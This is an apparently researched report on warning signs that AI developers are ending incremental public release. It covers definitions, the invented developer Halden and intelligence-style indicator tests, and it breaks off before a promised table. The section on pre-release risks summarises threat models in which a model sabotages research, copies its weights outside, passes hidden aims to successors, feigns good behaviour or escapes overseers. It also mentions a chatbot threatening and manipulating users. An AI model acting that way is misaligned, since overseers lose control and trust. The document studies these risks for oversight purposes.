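# Warning signs that AI developers are ending the incremental public release of new models

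## What incremental public release is and why developers adopted it

Incremental public release, which developers often call iterative deployment, is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI models to the public in small steps. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, worked out the reasoning for it in a series of documents from 2019 onwards, which are the source for most of the early history. Developers have always kept a new model inside the company for weeks or months before releasing it publicly, and have sometimes shared it with a few chosen outsiders for a further period.

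### From training to general availability

A language model begins with a training run, in which computers adjust the model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what follows into three stages, each with its own safeguards. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended) and monitors the model's behaviour closely. Once outsiders have access, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

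Internal deployment starts when the developer's own staff and systems use a model for real work, such as writing the company's code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines the term more narrowly, as use only by the developing organisation, so internal deployment ends once the first customer uses the model. The broader sense is more useful for comparing insiders' access with outsiders', because staff keep using a model after its launch and may have a version with fewer restrictions.

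This stage can last months. Stix and colleagues list a few known cases, including GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. They concede that there is little public evidence on internal use.

The external stage can be a restricted release, in which only vetted or invited outside organisations can use the model, or general availability, in which anyone who pays or signs up can use it. GPT-5.6 went through both in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to The Straits Times, in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026). It then set the public launch for 9 July, as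 ARY News reported in *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). Developers don't have to move a model from restricted release to general availability. When GPT-5.6 became public, Anthropic's Mythos, a model designed for cybersecurity professionals, was still open only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

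A developer can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. This can't be undone, and it can happen by accident. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### From GPT-2 to a doctrine

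In the first well-known case, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages. It had built four sizes of the model, and when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule: 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

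Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums where it expected misuse to surface, and four partner universities and institutes studied the model. OpenAI found discussion of misuse in public forums but no direct misuse, though Solaiman and colleagues admitted that the monitoring would probably miss a state-backed group. The schedule alone also could not keep others from developing the technology. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version.

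OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and gave more people access over time instead. It sold access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's computers and get a reply. OpenAI opened the API as a private beta and reviewed each customer's software before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). The company gave three reasons for keeping the weights: sales would pay for research, small firms could not afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the model. By March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list, so individuals in supported countries could sign up.

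ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI presented it as the latest step in its iterative deployment. Few people at the company expected much of it, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days.

The fullest statement of the doctrine is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023. OpenAI uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from operating them, because a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one and because expert predictions about AI had mostly been wrong. OpenAI (2024) later defined iterative deployment as "gradually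 putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" in a submission to a US government consultation on open weights.

In the 2023 text, OpenAI also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. It named help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race as things that might shift the balance, but gave no threshold for any of them. A reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping and promises to get everything right at some indefinite later point. The critic worried that the cautious phase would never arrive. Because OpenAI had described public release as conditional from the start, it could end the practice and say that it was following its own plan.

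### The case for public release

The oldest argument for incremental release is that outside users find faults that tests miss. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared for influence operations and limited the length of GPT-3's outputs to make long pieces of disinformation harder to produce. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. Meanwhile, the company caught hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had thought rare, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It also found that existing academic benchmarks often did not reflect these risks.

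Much of that learning took place while OpenAI still approved its customers one by one, so it is stronger evidence for letting outsiders use a model than for making it generally available. The chatbots that followed provide better evidence for general availability. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, reports that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats and tried to manipulate users.

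OpenAI also argued that if capable models arrive in small steps, people and institutions can see what the models do, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. This works only if the steps stay small. If a company launches a product every month but holds back its best model for a year, the public will still face a large jump in capability when that model comes out.

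Release also gives defenders tools, because a model that finds security holes is useful to whoever has to close them. During the GPT-5.6 restriction, OpenAI complained that such a process "keeps the best tools" from the users and businesses that need them, ARY News reported. Restricted release can meet part of this need. In 2024, OpenAI suggested that operators of critical infrastructure might get early access to a dangerous model, much as security researchers keep a vulnerability quiet until the vendor has patched it. Such access would include the large operators, but probably not a small firm running the same vulnerable software.

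The last argument for public release is that it spreads power. If only a company's staff can use the world's most capable system, they and whomever they choose to help have an advantage over everyone else. OpenAI expected wide access to decentralise power and bring more people into research. Access through an API does this only in part, since the developer can still withdraw it, but it does let outsiders know roughly what the technology can do.

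These arguments matched OpenAI's financial interests. Revenue was the first reason the company gave for launching its API, and it did not have to address in any of its documents what would happen if release became bad for business.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to incremental release is misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their operations, and cut them off. OpenAI cites the episode as a success for hosted access, because it could not have stopped the hackers if they had held the weights. But release also gave the hackers a tool they could use until somebody noticed. The potential harm from such a lapse grows as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right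 tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Release also helps rivals. A competitor can use a public model to speed up its own research, or train a cheaper model on the public model's answers, a technique called distillation. Stix and colleagues expect the resulting loss of the leader's advantage to become a reason for companies to cut back external deployment. They argue that once models can do the work of AI researchers, using them in-house could be worth far more than selling access. They also argue that a company has little reason to help its competitors if it believes the first to reach AGI will take the whole market.

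Public launches also add to the pressure to race, because one company's launch pushes the others to respond and leaves each with less time for testing. The sources support this more with reasoning than with measurements. Cyprus Mail reported that in the week of GPT-5.6's public launch, Elon Musk said his company was making its leading model, Grok 4.5, public too. The timing is weak evidence that one launch prompted the other. Ending public launches would not necessarily end the race. Stix and colleagues think companies might stop sharing information about their best systems and put all their effort into improving them internally.

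### Risks that begin before release

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, disputed the assumption behind the objections so far, that a model is harmless while it stays on the developer's own servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that crash tests suit cars because a car endangers people mainly once they drive it, but that a powerful model can do harm earlier. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Tests just before launch can't prevent any of this if the company has already been using the model for months. METR therefore asks for tests before widespread internal use, tighter security and monitoring, and disclosure that covers models the public cannot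 use.

Stix and colleagues also give reasons why the internal version may be riskier than the public one. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal system may also have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and even the training of its own successor. The report describes two scenarios. In one, a model that secretly pursues its own aims helps build the next model and passes those aims on. In the other, a company gains so much capability unobserved that it can escape democratic control. Both scenarios are projections, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence shows what access internal systems have.

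If internal use carries these risks, delaying only the public release may do little for safety or even reduce it, as *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues. The post tentatively recommends that nobody delay public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment. It appeared around the end of June 2026, when GPT-5.6 was still restricted, on a secondary blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Reletter's *AI Futures Research Notes* page lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's writers.

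The argument is that waiting until a model's public release to intervene may be too late. If a company uses a model internally for AI research, that model can help build a stronger successor, which may be able and inclined to seize control. Even if the catastrophe would come only after the successor's release, the successor would already have got its goals from the model that built it, or from the few people directing that model. By the time anyone tests it for launch, it may be capable of feigning good behaviour, outmanoeuvring the people who would hold it back, or escaping. A long delay before release also leaves the public and most of government unaware of how far the technology has come. Giving selected partners access can supply some of the missing scrutiny, but in the author's view it loses most of the benefit of public release.

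On misuse, the post's author concludes that delaying public release is good in the near term, unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, when society's general preparedness will matter more than any particular defence. The post also considers always keeping public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers. The author thinks this might work against misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline, and a sudden jump in public capability could then catch society unprepared. The author calls the acceleration of rivals' research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

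The post objects to delaying public release only when internal work continues at the same pace, and it accepts that a pause in public launches could be a first step towards a wider one. Its argument also rests on the judgement that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe. OpenAI's finding about Astra, which came two months later, does not undermine the argument about internal research, but it makes early release a riskier remedy.

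### Why early warning would be useful

Outsiders may want early warning that public release is ending, whether or not they support it. Most people learn what AI can do by using it or by hearing from those who have. Without new public models, legislators would be writing rules for systems they could not examine, and independent researchers would be testing old ones. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) object to leaving release decisions to a company's internal judgement, because the public then cannot see the danger it is accepting. Early warning would give governments time to require reports on internal models, and defenders time to negotiate access, while companies still had public launches to lose. That warning would have to come from indirect signs, because product launches alone can mislead. OpenAI's releases continued through autumn 2026 and included GPT-6.1 Sol, which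 the company advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. A company could keep launching such models long after it had stopped releasing its best work.

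## Deciding what would count as an end to public release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that staff at both companies were debating in November 2026 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Her report drew on more than two dozen sources. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company announced an end to public releases. A week earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, calling it "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

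Whether public release was ending that month depends on what "ending" means. Forecasters often face this problem. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", which nobody can answer until the question's writer says whether an announcement, permission to run tests or the first paid ride counts, since months may separate them. "Release" is just as ambiguous, since a developer can announce a model, offer it to partners and open it to everyone on three different dates.

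The forecasting site Metaculus asks its question writers to check whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event had happened, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will AI companies stop releasing their best models?" fails because even someone who knew every future launch would have to ask which companies and which models. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest replacing a question that fails with several specific ones.

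### Four ways public release could end

In a full stop, a developer no longer makes more capable models generally available. Mills's sources described this option. Safe Superintelligence has planned to work this way from the beginning. It says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues think the public will very likely never use the systems it builds on the way. At a company that has been selling models, a full stop looks at first like an ordinary gap between launches.

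A developer might still release every model to the public but wait longer each time, for example 40 days, then 100, then 250. No single launch would mark the end of public release, so a definition has to set a limit on the delay.

A developer can also keep releasing models on schedule but deliberately give the public a weaker version. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new language model, which makes it possible to offer different customers different capabilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarising the Axios report, mentions a proposal to offer access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications and keep the full capabilities from the public. Releasing a weaker model is a sign of an ending only if the stronger one is not for sale, because developers also sell smaller models to save customers money.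 *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra through the API.

Finally, a developer could continue releasing models, but in large jumps. It would still publish its best model from time to time, with nothing removed, but skip the versions in between. Anyone checking on launch day would find the public and the staff using the same model. But the public would no longer get the small steps on which OpenAI based its case for iterative deployment.

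### Three events that look like an end

A training pause delays the next model for a company's staff as well as its customers, so the lead of internal models over public ones need not grow. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that, to improve security, the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first long stage of training. Some of Mills's sources want companies to stop training new models entirely. That would also end public launches, but the companies would have no new models to withhold.

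A developer may also skip one version of a model and soon release a later one. OpenAI sold a GPT-6.1 Sol, but Rojas lists GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public never got a GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who had taken the missing version as a sign that the Astra line had ended would have been wrong by 17 November. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also improved on GPT-6 Astra, scoring 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work.

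In a staged rollout, some customers get the model before others. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI extended the model to Business and Pro subscribers a day after the rollout began. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it went to vetted partners. Until such a rollout is complete, outsiders can't tell it from the start of a permanent restriction.

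### The choices a definition must make

An observer could define the end of public release as one leading developer stopping or as the leading three all stopping. One company may stop because of its own troubles, and its customers can go to a rival. The practice is over once all three stop, but waiting for the third gives no early warning. Judging each company separately and then counting those that have stopped can provide early warning and also show when the practice has ended.

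It also has to specify which model the public must get. The easy test is whether the developer has released any improved model, because outsiders can measure public models themselves. But a company could pass this test with minor upgrades while its internal models moved further ahead of its public ones. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes more generally how a proxy can drift away from what its author cares about, and how people may start working to satisfy the proxy. Requiring the release of the best internal model is closer to the worry, but outsiders know about that model only if the developer tells them. A workable compromise is to take an internal model that the developer has confirmed and ask whether the public has since got anything as good.

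Access for vetted users brings some of the benefits of public release. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and it published a system card for the model, the company's first for one it did not make generally available. But if such access counted as public release, a developer could serve only fifty chosen firms indefinitely without meeting the definition of ending it.

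The time limit could be six or twelve months. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months when it was firmly committed to iterative deployment. By Stix and colleagues' account, it also finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. Both cases are reasons to choose twelve months, since they suggest a company can hold a model back for six months or more without ending public release. The pace of releases in 2026 is a reason to choose six. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks, and at that rate a company could skip four models before a twelve-month limit ran out.

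The last choice is whether to count cases where a government ordered the restriction. The cause makes no difference to people who want to use the model, but it matters for judging a company's intentions. Motives are often mixed, however, and outsiders hear only the stated one. OpenAI attributed the GPT-5.6 restriction to a government request, while Anthropic noted that its own safety policy had not required it to restrict Mythos Preview. It is simpler to count every case and record the reason given.

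### Why internal deployment is hard to date

A time limit would most obviously start on the day the developer's staff began to use the model, but that day can be hard to identify. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model may go from experimental use to operational reliance without any one moment that is clearly "deployment". For example, the limit could start when a researcher tries a half-trained model on old programming problems, when a colleague then uses it to fix a real fault, or a month later, when the team depends on it to check all its code.

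Anthropic gives an unusually precise date for the start of Mythos Preview's internal deployment, but that date is still open to argument. The company opened the first early version to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. It saved several snapshots during training, and most of the test results in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* come from the final one. According to the card, staff also came to use the model "quite broadly" as they gained experience with it, often giving it more freedom and checking in less often than with earlier models. Anthropic gives no date for that change.

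Developers can also change internal systems more freely than products. Customers want a stable version, but staff can retrain an internal model on company data every day, connect it to new tools or split it into variants for different jobs. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March it may have quite different capabilities, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Outsiders would not notice these changes, because a purely internal model produces no user reports or press reviews.

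Company policies don't supply a usable date either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists approval for internal use separately from deployment and applies to internal models only "in some cases". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, is more specific. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. But it may make that determination well after staff start using the model. Two American state laws refer to "extensive" internal use but don't define the word.

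It is therefore better to start counting when the developer publicly confirms the model, a date anyone can check. However, the count then starts late. For example, the Mythos Preview card mentions a policy update from April, so it came out more than a month after internal use began. If a developer says nothing about its internal models, the count never starts.

### The standard definition and two variants

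These choices lead to the following standard definition:

> A leading developer has ended incremental public release if it confirms that it has a model more capable overall than any it offers the public, and then goes 180 days without making a model at least as capable as that one generally available. The 180 days must end on or before 31 December 2027.

This report treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leading developers and judges each separately. It counts models that the developer has confirmed since 1 January 2026 in a dated publication, such as a system card, a risk report or a launch page. A press report based on unnamed sources, like the one in Axios, does not count as confirmation.

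A model becomes generally available when anyone in the developer's home country who pays or signs up can give it work of their own choosing, without individual vetting. A product that runs the model only on tasks the developer chooses does not qualify, so releasing a mathematics service built on a withheld model would not end the wait for general availability.

The test of whether two models are equally capable is their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. If Epoch cannot score a model because it cannot use it, the public model must at least match the withheld one on most of the benchmarks for which the developer has published results for both. If there are no such results, the test is the developer's written comparison of the two models. Without a written comparison, the withheld model continues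 to count as unmatched, because only the developer could supply the missing evidence.

Government-ordered restrictions count as an end to public release, with the cause recorded. Releasing the model after day 180 does not cancel the event, but it shows that the ending was temporary. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also recommends a fallback for sources that disappear. If a developer deletes a page, an archived copy replaces it or, if there is none, a dated news report does.

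The looser variant keeps the 180 days but makes it harder for a public release to stop the clock. The public model must match the confirmed one overall and must also do everything that the developer lets vetted customers do with the confirmed model. This catches cases where the developer deliberately makes the public version weaker. The variant uses vetted customers' access rather than staff access because staff nearly always have some version with fewer safeguards, so almost every launch would look like an end to public release.

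The stricter variant describes a full stop across the industry. All three developers must, at the same time, have gone 365 days after confirming a more capable model without making generally available any model that scores higher on the ECI than their best public model did at the start of that period. Restrictions ordered by a government don't count. One small upgrade from one company would prevent this event, but if it did occur, it would leave little doubt that the developers had ended incremental public release.

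A training pause can't meet any of the three definitions on its own, since each requires a confirmed model that the public doesn't have. A growing delay meets the standard definition only when it passes 180 days, so earlier increases are at most warning signs. Large jumps are harder to catch, because a developer that disclosed each model only on launch day could release one very large improvement a year without meeting any of the definitions.

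### An invented developer

Suppose one of the three leading developers is Halden, whose best public model is Halden 4. On 10 January 2027 it publishes a system card for Halden 5, calls it more capable overall than Halden 4, and gives it only to vetted customers. On 1 April it makes Halden 4.5 generally available, with an ECI score between those of Halden 4 and Halden 5. On 15 June it releases Halden 5 Public to everyone. This version has the same ECI score as Halden 5 but blocks advanced cybersecurity work that vetted customers can still do. Halden releases nothing else that year. Day 180, counting from 10 January, is 9 July.

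| Definition | Has Halden ended public release? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | Yes, on 9 July 2027 | The public version still lacks the cybersecurity work open to vetted customers |
| Standard | No | Halden 5 Public arrived on day 156 with an equal ECI score |
| Stricter | No | Halden 4.5 beat Halden 4 on day 81 |

If Halden 5 Public came out two months later, on 15 August, Halden would meet the standard definition on 9 July as well, because Halden 4.5 is less capable than Halden 5. The answer under the stricter variant would still be "no", whatever the other two companies did.

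Two observers could agree on every date in this story and still disagree about whether Halden had stopped releasing its best work. A small security firm without vetted access could reasonably use the looser variant, because it still can't buy the capability it needs. An office worker who uses Halden 5 Public to write reports would only have had to wait five months.

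## How to test whether an indicator is any good

An indicator is something outsiders can observe that is more likely if public release is ending than if it is continuing. Much of the news about AI companies can be mistaken for one. A late launch or a cautious interview is consistent with a developer being about to keep its best models to itself, but both also happen at developers that continue releasing models.

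Intelligence services have faced the same difficulty since the start of the Cold War. In about 1948, American agencies began to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before a war. Grabo (2002), a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, describes this work in *Anticipating Surprise*, which she wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She thought analysts learned a great deal from drawing up such a list, but that ticking off its items "has never produced warning, and it never will".

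*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a related method for US Army planners. An organisation lists the assumptions its plans depend on, then chooses signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure. A 2002 book with the same title, also from RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making. For example, a software firm that builds its products on each new OpenAI model is assuming that OpenAI will keep selling its new models.

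Together, these works cover five tests of an indicator: its likelihood ratio, its lead time, how easy it is to observe, how hard it is to fake, and how independent it is of other indicators.

### Likelihood ratio

Grabo thought the crucial question about a warning sign might be how rare it is, meaning how often it has appeared in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. Armies hold exercises all the time, so an exercise is weak evidence that war is coming. Giving field commanders authority over nuclear weapons is stronger evidence, because armies almost never do it unless they are preparing to fight.

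An indicator's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the indicator if release is ending, divided by the chance of seeing it if release is continuing. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally common in both cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer puts the chance that a developer is ending public release at 5%, then sees an indicator that appears in 60% of cases where release is ending and 20% of cases where it is continuing. Out of 1,000 such developers, 50 are ending release, and 30 of those show the indicator. The other 950 are continuing, and 190 of those show it. So 30 of the 220 developers that show the indicator are ending release, which raises the observer's estimate from 5% to 13.6%.

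Bayes' theorem gives the same answer more quickly:

> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 19, which is again a chance of 13.6%. Seeing the indicator nearly triples the estimated chance of an ending, but continued release is still far more likely.

An indicator can be valuable even if it is absent from most endings. If one appears in only 30% of endings but in 1% of continuing cases, its likelihood ratio is 30, and seeing it would raise the chance of an ending from 5% to 61%. However, it would miss seven endings out of ten.

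Grabo describes two attempts to apply the theorem to past crises. One used the evidence available before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. In mid-September the odds were more than 3 to 1 against the missiles being there. By the end of the first week of October, a week before the discovery, they were even. In the other test, the odds as of mid-November 1950 were 3 to 1 that China would intervene in the Korean War on a large scale, which it did later that month.

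She warns that such exercises can make the method look better than it is. Someone who selects the evidence afterwards may leave out the false and irrelevant reports that analysts had to sort through at the time. Anyone testing an indicator on AI companies' past launches can easily make the same mistake, and has to count the times when the indicator appeared and the model came out as usual.

### Lead time

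Lead time is the number of days between an indicator becoming visible and the event it warns of. An indicator can occur weeks before outsiders learn of it, as the start of Claude Mythos Preview's internal use did, and those weeks don't count as lead time.

Under the standard definition, a developer's confirmation of a better model gives at most 180 days' warning of an ending. An indicator that first becomes visible 60 days after the confirmation gives at most 120 days' warning. Only signs that come before the confirmation can give more than 180.

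How much lead time an indicator needs to give depends on how long the response takes. Dewar and colleagues ask planners whether they will get a warning that an assumption is failing early enough for their response to take effect. If planners expect no warning, Dewar and colleagues ask whether they could respond quickly enough after the assumption fails. Planners who would have time to respond may wait, and others should consider acting now. A security firm that needs 30 days to obtain vetted access to a model can wait for an indicator with 60 days' lead time. A legislature that needs a year to pass a disclosure law can't wait for the developer to confirm that it is withholding a model.

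Lead times should be ranges, because plans slip. Grabo cites the deception researcher Barton Whaley, who found that of 162 military operations with a planned start date, about 44% began late and 5% began early. She advised analysts to concentrate on whether an attack was probable and to treat its date as the least reliable part of any forecast. Signs of preparation don't necessarily increase as the date approaches. Armies make their most visible movements weeks or months ahead, and a lull often follows.

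### Observability

An indicator is observable if outsiders would probably learn of it when it happened. How observable it is determines what they can conclude when they see nothing. Grabo distinguishes a true negative, where analysts have checked and an expected preparation has not taken place, from a lack of information. She disliked the phrase "we have no evidence that" when analysts had little chance of getting the evidence.

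Hearing nothing about an indicator is very weak evidence against an ending if outsiders rarely learn when it occurs. Suppose the indicator with a ratio of 3 is always public when it occurs. If it does not appear, the chance of an ending falls from 5% to 2.6%. Now suppose it happens inside the company and outsiders learn of it only one time in ten. If they learn of it, the chance still rises to 13.6%, but if they hear nothing, it falls only to 4.8%.

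This calculation assumes that news gets out equally often whether or not release is ending. A developer that is withdrawing its models from the public may also publish less about them, which would hide the indicator just when outsiders need it.

Good general knowledge of an organisation can make outsiders overconfident. According to Grabo, Western intelligence had better sources in East Berlin in 1961 than anywhere else in the communist world, and expected a leak before any major move. East Germany and the Soviet Union still closed the border through the city almost without warning. People who follow AI companies closely could make the same error, since they may know a lot about a company's products and staff but nothing about a decision its executives made last week.

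An indicator also needs someone who can monitor it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name who will monitor each signpost and to check that they are able to. Anyone who reads company announcements can track launch dates, but comparing capabilities may require an organisation such as Epoch AI.

### Cost of faking

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous, genuine and preferably difficult to misrepresent. Signposts based on statements are easy to misrepresent. In September 1962 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the weapons going to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes", while the Soviet Union was sending strategic missiles there. Grabo considers such political deception probably the easiest kind of deception and one of the cheapest. Hiding an army is much harder, and the Soviet Union made no great effort to conceal the forces it assembled before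 invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

An executive can easily promise continued public access. If a company that planned to end public releases would be just as likely to make that promise as one that didn't, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 1. Making the best model generally available is much harder to fake, because customers can test it and the company gives up the exclusive use it was suspected of wanting to keep.

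A company might also exaggerate its reluctance to release a model, perhaps to impress investors with the model's power. But refusing to sell the model costs the company revenue, so several months of refusal are better evidence of real reluctance than a dramatic warning on launch day.

Honest sources can mislead too. During the Korean War, the United States planned a fake amphibious landing, and only the most senior commanders knew it was a bluff. Grabo notes that the officers planning the naval bombardment believed the landing was real. AI company staff could similarly describe, in good faith, a plan their executives have already dropped.

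### Independence

If the observer sees a second indicator with a ratio of 3, the odds rise from 3:19 to 9:19, and the chance of an ending becomes 32.1%. This is correct only if the two indicators are independent both among developers that are ending release and among those that are continuing. Within each group, developers showing the first indicator must be no more or less likely than the rest to show the second.

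If the second indicator repeats the first, the chance stays at 13.6%. An observer who used both Mills's report and Business Today's summary of it would be counting the same interviews twice. Grabo made the same point about newspapers, whose coverage of a foreign crisis often reflected what the government had told reporters. In the year before North Korea invaded the South in 1950, US intelligence received about one report a month predicting an attack on a particular date. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted most or all of these reports.

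Most pairs of indicators overlap partly. Suppose that, among developers already showing the first indicator, 80% of those ending release also show the second, but so do 60% of those continuing. The second indicator then has a ratio of only 1.33, so seeing it raises the chance that a developer is ending release from 13.6% to 17.4%. Indicators can overlap because they share a cause. After a security scare, a developer might postpone a launch and its executives might change their tone in the same week, whatever its long-term plans. Signs from loosely connected parts of the business, such as customer contracts and recruitment, are less likely to overlap.

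### Estimating a ratio without an observed ending

None of the three leading developers has yet stopped public release for good, so nobody can count how often an indicator came before an ending. The 60% in the example's likelihood ratio therefore has no data behind it. The 20% is easier to estimate, because developers have been releasing models for years and anyone can count how often an indicator appeared during that time. That estimate is reliable only if the past still resembles the present.

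*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on intelligence analysis, explains that when an event seems unique, people judge its probability by how easily they can imagine a path leading to it. According to the text, lacking a plausible story is equally misleading, because people then dismiss the event. The Axios report makes the path to internal-only models very easy to imagine, which is a reason to be careful with it.

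A partial remedy is to study long delays in releasing models instead of an end to public releases. For example, an observer can check which indicators came before OpenAI's delays with GPT-2 and GPT-4. But OpenAI eventually released both models to the public, and an indicator that predicts a delay may not predict an end to releases. Grabo thought crises that ended without war were less useful for the same reason, since analysts could never be sure which preparations had been real.

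There are also few such cases, and small counts can produce estimates of 0% or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession prevents this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance of it happening next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose an indicator has never appeared in 20 ordinary periods between launches. The simple estimate of its frequency is zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite and a single sighting conclusive. The rule instead gives 1/22, or about 4.5%.

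By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its chance in each trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because an event with chance *p* fails to occur *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For 20 periods without the event, the limit is 15%. If the indicator appears in 60% of endings, its ratio could be 13 under the first rule but only 4 at the rule of three's limit. Seeing the indicator would raise a 5% chance of an ending to 41% with a ratio of 13, or to 17% with a ratio of 4.

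Both rules assume that the trials are independent and alike, but the leading developers are not independent, because they respond to the same rivals and governments. It is also unclear how far back to count. Three developers observed for four years without an ending make 12 developer-years, for which the rule of succession gives a 7% chance of an ending per developer per year. Counting only the latest year leaves three developer-years and gives a 20% chance. The longer record has more data, but much of it concerns models that nobody had much reason to withhold.

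The rest is judgement, and the observer should say so, but numbers still make it clearer. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, found that colleagues who had worked together on estimates attached quite different probabilities to words like "probable". On one scale that Grabo reproduces, "probable" covers 60% to 90%. An observer who thinks an indicator would appear in 40% to 80% of endings, and in 20% of continuing cases, can give its ratio as 2 to 4. If the indicator appears, the 5% chance of an ending rises to between 9.5% and 17.4%, and a reader who disagrees can see which figure to change.

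However, such figures look more exact than they are. Grabo adds that an analyst who dislikes the result can lower the ratios until it feels right. This is harder to do if the analyst writes the ratios down before checking whether the indicator has appeared.

### Choosing between early and reliable warning

Suppose an observer raises an alarm once a confirmed model has gone a set number of days without a public model matching it. If the threshold is below 180 days, every ending under the standard definition will trigger the alarm, but so will many delays. The invented figures below cover 1,000 withheld models, 50 of which will still be unmatched at day 180.

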